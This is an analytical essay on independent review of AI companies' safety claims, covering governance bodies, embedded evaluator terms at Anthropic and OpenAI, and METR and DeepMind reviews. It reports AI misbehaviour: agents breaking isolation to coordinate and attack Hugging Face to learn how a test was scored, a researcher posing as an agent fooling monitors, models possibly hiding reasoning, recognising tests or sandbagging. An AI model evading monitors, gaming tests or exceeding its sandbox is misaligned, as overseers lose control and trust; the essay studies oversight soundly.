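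Delegation draws on the knowledge of Boeing's engineers, who understand their aircraft far better than officials do, and the FAA relied on it through decades of falling accident rates. But those engineers work for a company with a stake in the verdict. Pay may not be the main problem, since the auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment favoured a fictional client that could not pay them.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past rubber seals in a booster rocket on a very cold morning. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, although many people had concluded that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, analysed the damage each time and judged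 it acceptable, and each judgement then became the starting point for the next. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. An AI developer could gradually accept more risk in the same way if it approves each new model by comparing it with the last.

On the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the manufacturer's own managers overruled them. The presidential commission on the accident found that the discussion had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern. A clear pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. Seals suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven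 with damage is 35 in 10,626, or about 0.3%.

Investigators studied these cases because they ended in disaster. They show how a review can fail but not how often reviews do.

### Which conditions an AI review shares

| | Repeated similar cases | Known outcomes | Agreed standards | Power to refuse | Independence from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA committees | Yes | Partly, rarely for refused drugs | Mostly | No, advice only | Mostly, with some ties |
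| NeurIPS committees | Yes | Weak (citations) | Loose | Yes | Mostly |
| Ethics boards | Yes | Rarely | Written, but unevenly applied | Yes | Partly, often at the same institution |
| Aircraft certification | Few new designs, many flights | Yes, after investigation | Detailed | Yes | Weak where delegated |
| AI reviews | Few, and models change quickly | Rarely | Loose, often set by the developer | Usually not | Varies, but depends on the developer for access |

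The ratings are rough, but AI reviews rank worst or close to worst in nearly every column. Meeting several of the conditions doesn't guarantee good judgement. NeurIPS committees have thousands of similar cases, the power to refuse and fairly independent members, yet a second committee rejects half of the papers that the first accepts.

Reviewers of AI systems can repeat tests more easily than reviewers in medicine or spaceflight. A drug committee can't quickly rerun a trial, and NASA couldn't launch the same shuttle a thousand times. With enough access, AI reviewers can test the same model thousands of times, and two panels can examine identical copies without knowing each other's results. These methods would help much less with predicting whether a release will eventually cause a disaster.

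### Whether a flawed review is better than none

Defenders of these bodies can reply that the alternative to a noisy committee is often no outside check, and the history of American drug regulation supports them. Before 1962, companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. Congress then required evidence that drugs worked, and expert panels from the National Academy of Sciences reviewed those already on sale. By 1984 the FDA had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective. Companies had been selling those products for years, and many doctors presumably believed they worked. The review succeeded partly because the new law gave the panels a standard to apply and the FDA the power to act on their findings.

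The NeurIPS experiments are weaker evidence for the same reply. The 2021 committees disagreed roughly one-third less often than they would have if they had decided at random, and a second committee caught errors that the first had missed.

But review can also do harm if other people relax because of it, as may have happened with the Nimrod. Suppose a company's staff catch 60% of dangerous models on their own, so 40% get through. The company then adds an outside panel, which catches 30% of the dangerous models that reach it. If the staff rely on the panel and now catch only 40%, then 60% reach the panel and 42% get through, slightly more than before. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much an AI company's staff relax when they expect an outside review.

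## Which bodies review AI companies, and on what terms

How far a company can safely rely on an outside review depends on what the reviewers can see and whether anyone has to act on their findings. In the autumn of 2026, the body with the clearest power to stop a release at OpenAI was a committee of part-time directors who got most of their evidence from the company's staff. The outsiders with the closest view of the systems could publish criticism but could not stop a release.

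### Boards and trustees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Since 2024 it has had the authority to delay a release until OpenAI deals with the committee's safety concerns. Under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the committee can also order stronger safeguards or halt a release that the company's own thresholds would allow. Company leaders brief it on the test results, so a bias in how staff read those results can easily reach the committee.

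Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He described these figures as rough beliefs and doubted that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm, according to Raj (2026) in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

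Appointing someone this worried makes the committee less likely to share the staff's optimism. But his estimates would be hard to combine with an absolute safety standard. If a single release contributed only a thousandth of his 4%, that would still be 400 times Buhl and colleagues' sample limit of one in ten million. A member with such beliefs has to either oppose nearly every release or ask whether each one makes the overall situation worse, which is a much looser test.

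Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power. Its trustees own no Anthropic stock and choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic designed the arrangement so that they would eventually choose a majority. The trustees can ask for an outside review, but they usually learn of a risk report only after the company has approved it. They could therefore help replace a careless board, but probably not in time to stop a particular model. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

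### Government and international bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that ran the simulated hacking exercises on Astra, tests models that companies agree to share. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary. The civil servants at these agencies don't profit from a launch, but they can't use such agreements to block one, and they need the companies' goodwill to see the next model early.

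Governments can also stop a model through export controls. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used them to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, then reversed the order after 18 days. Officials made both decisions at their own discretion, with no legal procedure for reviewing the models first.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, restrict it or withdraw it from the market. The panel can't order any of this itself, and the Commission gained these powers only in August 2026.

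The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is further from any decision. Its forty experts assess research on AI in general and don't inspect companies. Member states appoint them from a shortlist drawn up by the Secretary-General. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has not established its independence from industry or governments. The panel's first report names its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions and includes no declarations of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, publishes such declarations in a searchable database.

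Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. They say that none of this proves the panel is captured. Dignum served on the earlier UN body that recommended creating it, so she isn't hostile to the idea. Their objection to the evidence is probably more serious than the one about funding, because even scrupulously independent members would repeat a developer's mistakes if they had no other evidence.

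### The September pledges

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with continuing access to its internal systems. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of them "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

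The pledges would have changed much about METR's earlier work at OpenAI. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared their most capable internal models and other private information, then approved what METR could disclose.

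A pilot review of OpenAI's AI monitoring system, which began in July, gave outside evaluators deeper access but no more freedom to publish. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted.

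Later in September, OpenAI set out what it wanted from outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, counts four areas of work and seven principles. One principle is that a company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules, where it mostly protects the company's reputation.

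On 29 September, US President Donald Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures. Trump has called the one-page agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force and leaves open who chooses the evaluators, what they may see and what they may publish.

The companies and the evaluators had to settle the terms of review in private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.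 By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened. Meanwhile, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November. Each company's terms vary by evaluator, so the table names the evaluators where a term applies to only one or two.

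| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff; SecureBio and Faculty on narrower terms | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Systems they can see | METR: roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see | Selected models, data and records for each agreed task; no internal Slack messages |
| Off limits | METR: customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Apollo: anything OpenAI withholds for security, trade secrets or technical reasons |
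| Whom they can question | METR: staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Apollo: approved employees, and others once OpenAI knows |
| Control over publication | METR: no veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Apollo and Transluce: OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Disputed redactions | METR can object publicly | Apollo and Transluce can say how redactions affected their conclusions |
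| Conflicts of interest | No shares in Anthropic and no dependence on it; METR's team can't share its work with other METR staff | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods; OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and give the public their conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the METR team has company hardware and office space. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds details of its model architecture from the team because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally share them, after internal approval,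 when the stakes justify it.

Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier, so Anthropic restricts its publishing more than OpenAI restricts Transluce's. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, also began with limited rights. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

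OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* assigns each of its four assessors a separate job. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, a large improvement on the three days it had with Astra. It will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

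METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. A second METR project, on OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence, but a company that might be acquired has a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

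Transluce will assess how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more, and will publish what they asked for and what OpenAI refused. If they disagree with OpenAI about access or redactions, they must first go to their contact at the company, and can then go to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't resolve the disagreement, they can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

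Transluce will also give the committee its complete, unredacted findings. This may be the most useful of OpenAI's terms, because the committee can stop a release and will have evidence unedited by company leaders. It also partly makes up for the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, though the public will have to trust the committee to act on those results.

### Approved employees and attestation

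OpenAI's rules on assessors' conversations with its staff have drawn some of the strongest criticism. Apollo's assessors can talk to employees on an approved list. If anyone else contacts them, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who isn't on the list therefore can't raise a concern through Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

A second rule, attestation, governs what Apollo may publish from the conversations it has. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if it confirms the fact independently, for example from the monitor's logs, or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines and Apollo can't confirm it independently, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused an attestation and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

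The rule is defensible because employees can be wrong about other teams' work and a casual remark is poor evidence for a public accusation. But it works badly for facts that only one person knows. Stasser and Titus found that groups tend to miss such facts even when nobody is trying to hide them, and here the company can also keep them out of the published report.

When assessors report a refusal, readers learn something, but how much depends on how often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose it would decline to confirm 10% of harmless statements, to protect trade secrets, and 60% of damaging ones. A refusal then multiplies the odds that the statement was damaging by six. If OpenAI would decline 40% of harmless statements and still 60% of damaging ones, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. Assessors could help readers interpret refusals by publishing how many attestations they requested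 and how many OpenAI granted.

### Whether this is employee-level access

Critics say that OpenAI's arrangements are nothing like what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. She also objected that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She thinks conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots", which documents chosen in advance can't do.

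Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and calls the assessors good choices, but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That check was the first task on Amodei's list in September, and it is the one where a company has the most reason to prefer its own account.

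OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that they have a way to get statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, one of its managers, said the company was granting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims. In its announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord but doesn't mention Altman's pledge.

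OpenAI has a fair case under the Accord, which asks for independent assessment without defining it, but not under the pledge. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it has no obvious reason to play down a partnership it has just announced. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. Whether OpenAI keeps to that plan will be better evidence of its intentions than the terms of a first pilot.

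### How independent an unpaid evaluator can be

METR is on both companies' lists, so its independence matters more than any other evaluator's. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, which pays it no fee but funds computing power and provides equipment and workspace.

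Evaluators who refuse payment avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, but others remain. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, agents tended to favour their client's side even when paid a fixed fee. Evaluators also need access to do their work, and a company can withdraw it without giving a reason. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

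METR and Redwood have acknowledged feeling this pressure. OpenAI at first allowed them two days on site to investigate the attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This grew to six days over three trips. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The researchers then changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from redactions, the report lost nothing important to their conclusions, but that their drafting and editing decisions took account of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Reviewers who soften a report for that reason may be acting in the public interest, but they still give readers a milder account.

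Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest.

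Some evidence also supports the argument about staffing. The Hugging Face investigation involved so much material that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Six people at Anthropic can do far more than three visitors could, but they will still have to choose which small part of the company's work to read.

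Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, which answer part of the criticism. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to redactions. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement. The company compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can penalise the bank, and the bank can't dismiss them.

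The case for using METR is that few organisations know enough about advanced models to notice when a test is misleading. Financial auditors have stricter rules partly because there are many qualified accountants. In AI evaluation, a rule that excluded everyone with friends at an AI company might exclude most people able to do the work. METR has also shown that it can disagree with Anthropic. It wrote in May that it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion about Opus 4.6 based on the published evidence alone, and five months later Anthropic gave it the deepest access of any evaluator.

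That choice matters because a company that picks its own reviewers can get a lenient review without pressuring anyone. Suppose four equally skilled evaluators differ only in how much evidence they need before raising an alarm, and their criteria in the signal-detection model vary around the neutral 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the most lenient of the four will have a criterion of about 1.26. A reviewer with that criterion catches 59% of dangerous systems, compared with 77% for a neutral one. Anthropic doesn't appear to have chosen its reviewers for leniency, but the Accord wouldn't prevent a company from doing so.

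Relying on METR at both companies also means that if its methods miss something, such as a kind of deception, both reviews will probably miss it. OpenAI's use of four organisations helps in principle, but each has a different task, so they will seldom check the same claim.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

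The three researchers have since criticised the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge that makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and said that nobody had a good answer. Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, presents the dismissals in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* as proof that letting those companies police themselves is dangerous.

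These accounts are compatible, since the researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule and still be right that OpenAI shares too little with its evaluators. A company has to be able to enforce such rules, particularly when it holds information that could help attackers. Former employees also have reasons to present their departure favourably. Koch's conclusion is therefore stronger than the known facts support.

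The dismissals could discourage other employees from mentioning problems to assessors, even if OpenAI was right about all three. Employees don't know exactly where OpenAI draws the line between helpful and inappropriate sharing, but they know that three colleagues lost their jobs over what they shared. Under Apollo's terms, employees who aren't on the approved list also know that OpenAI will learn of their approach before the conversation properly begins.

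## What outside reviews of AI companies have found

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published reviews of AI companies' safety claims, most of them about Anthropic. Together with a few reviews by other groups, these are the closest thing outside reviewers of AI have to a track record. METR usually agreed that the risk was low but objected to part of the company's reasoning.

### The pilot review of October 2025

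Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

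METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, and samples of data from alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that training hadn't penalised the model for writing down incriminating thoughts. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched Anthropic's answers.

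The list of assumptions led to the most useful discovery. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If training may have taught the model to leave out incriminating thoughts, their absence from its written reasoning is weaker evidence that its aims are good.

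METR rated 16 of Anthropic's claims. It agreed with 14, mostly agreed with the other two, and found significant problems with the support for five, though none serious enough to overturn the conclusion. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might recognise a test or conceal a goal by something like instinct, without writing out its reasoning. The alignment test results could then look good whether or not the model was safe. METR thought this unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much damage, a reason that gets weaker with each new model.

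An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, compared with three and nine in the final version. Anthropic fixed many of the issues between the two versions, so the published count understates how much METR's criticism changed.

### Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's monitors

In March 2026 METR completed two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of the 3 March revision. It again had the unredacted text and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. Its main worry was still that the model might notice it was being tested. METR now also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and other such behaviour could have gone undetected too.

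METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Weeks without a major incident are rather weak evidence about catastrophic risk. For example, an overseer might think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a 20% chance that a dangerous model would cause a visible incident in its first weeks. An uneventful start should then lower the 10% only to about 8%. The estimate should fall even less if a dangerous model would be likely to wait for a better opportunity.

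METR examined four companies for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Its June 2026 progress report describes one test from this work, in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors.

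The reassuring half of that result depends on the assumption that a model has to plan its attack in text a monitor can read. In October 2025, METR had questioned a similar assumption about simple reasoning, such as recognising a test. Defeating a monitor takes more planning, so the assumption is more plausible here, at least for current models.

### A review from the outside

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed it with almost no access. Six reviewers each worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four months of one person's time in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could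 comment on a draft near the end.

DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a very skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation before it could do severe harm, and that Gemini did poorly on tests of these abilities. If both are necessary, DeepMind only needs to show that Gemini lacks one of them.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe. This technique comes from safety engineering and counters the confirmation bias of whoever wrote the safety case. Each reviewer read the safety case alone and listed concerns before the group discussed it. They then looked for "defeaters" (reasons why a step in the argument might fail), searched for real events that contradicted its premises, and wrote three opposing arguments.

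One premise was that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers answered with two accidents that caused severe harm without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

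Accidents show that one harmful change can get past ordinary checks, which is enough to support the objection, even though they don't show that a saboteur would escape detection. The objection is weaker on the size of the harm. DeepMind's safety case didn't define "severe", so the reviewers set their own minimum of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss was below that minimum. DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as harm to humanity, a standard that even the CrowdStrike failure might not meet. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about what "severe" means.

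Barrett and colleagues found moderate evidence that Gemini lacked stealth on par with top humans in the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. DeepMind hadn't ruled out that Gemini was deliberately underperforming, and some of the tests overlapped. DeepMind also hadn't specified where the model would be used, so "internal deployment" might mean one research group or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

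The reviewers concluded that the safety case had important gaps, but they did not claim that Gemini was dangerous. They don't report that DeepMind changed anything as a result. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it as research, so they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. People who look for flaws will find some in almost any argument, so it would help to know how many the same team would find in a good safety case.

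The reviewers also lost time because they lacked access and had to reconstruct material that DeepMind may already have had, such as an analysis of how the model could cause harm. With closer contact, they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for what was missing.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had far more material than they could read when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR reported that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of them joined the attack. Three investigators reading nothing but those messages and files for six eight-hour days would have had about seven seconds for each one.

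The investigators relied on AI agents whose judgement they distrusted, which weakens some findings more than others. If an agent flags a message that plans part of the attack, a person can read it and check. A claim that the records contain nothing else important is harder to check, because it depends on everything the agent did not flag. The investigators could read a random sample of the rest, but even if they read 300 items and found nothing important, by the rule of thumb for clean runs up to 1% of the total, or about 700 messages and files, could still matter.

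METR also concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers. A few messages can show that some agents had that motive, but they can show it was the main one only if they are typical, and the investigators had limited means of checking that.

### The finding that progress had doubled

METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report twice. The first review, in October, relied on the report alone. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

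In November METR published two assessments based on much deeper access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive.

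METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark figures below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the staff productivity figure.

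| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement of the pace | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| Productivity as reported by users of the best internal model | About 12 |

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

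The staff's twelvefold estimate doesn't necessarily contradict a doubling. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work overall would go about twice as fast. But the estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR's own trial had shown how wrong programmers can be about their speed.

METR's staff disagreed about the doubling, though most of those who worked on the assessment accepted it, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa had estimated from the amount of code Anthropic was producing that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, but he noted that colleagues disagreed (Kwa, 2026). Researchers' output can double without progress doubling, because progress also depends on computing power. By publishing such disagreements, METR gives readers some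 idea of how uncertain the estimate is.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's view of what might slow further progress changed several times as it received more detail, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers without that detail can hardly tell whether METR's final view is right.

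Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

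His second argument for the redactions is good, because publishing the recipe could increase the danger METR was measuring. But Anthropic's willingness to publish the main finding is weak evidence of how it would treat an unwelcome one. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the company planned to go public later that month, and rapid progress may attract investors as much as it worries safety researchers.

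### Whether Anthropic had said otherwise

The public version of Anthropic's August report acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic again said it had seen no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

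METR and Anthropic were measuring different things. METR's doubling includes everything that made the models improve faster. Anthropic's threshold, quoted in the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", counts only what AI contributed. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, so AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8. On those figures, METR was right that the rate had doubled, and Anthropic was right that AI alone had not doubled it.

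But METR's starting point was a period when Anthropic's researchers already used AI. Suppose that AI had made progress 10% faster in that period. The rate without AI would then have been 0.91, and AI's total contribution today would be 0.09 + 0.8 = 0.89. That gives a multiple of 1.98, which is almost at the threshold. If the overall acceleration were 3 instead of 2, AI's multiple would be at least 2.6, and if it were 1.3, only about 1.2. The evidence therefore can't establish whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold.

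METR also had newer data, because Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October, after the period its August report covered. Even so, the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" made the company sound further from its threshold than it privately estimated. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, went further, writing that they appeared to have crossed it. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

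### Why reviewers accept the conclusion and fault the argument

| Review | Company's conclusion | Main objection | What else METR's agreement relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Accepted | The model may recognise tests without saying so | Opus 4's limited abilities |
| METR, March 2026 | Accepted | Tests had missed minor misbehaviour | Weeks of public use without a major incident |
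| METR, May 2026, on automated research | Accepted | The published evidence was not enough | Its own measurements and months of public use |
| METR, November 2026 | Accepted on risk, doubted on the threshold | "Not yet by a factor of 2" was too definite | Anthropic's private data |
| Barrett and colleagues, April 2026 | Left open | Doubtful premises and weak tests | – |

The risks may still have been low, since a company can reach the right conclusion by a poor argument. METR also had good reasons to think so besides Anthropic's argument, as the last column of the table shows. But some of those reasons are ceasing to apply. Limited abilities no longer make a model safe once it helps double the pace of research, and unreleased models have no record of public use.

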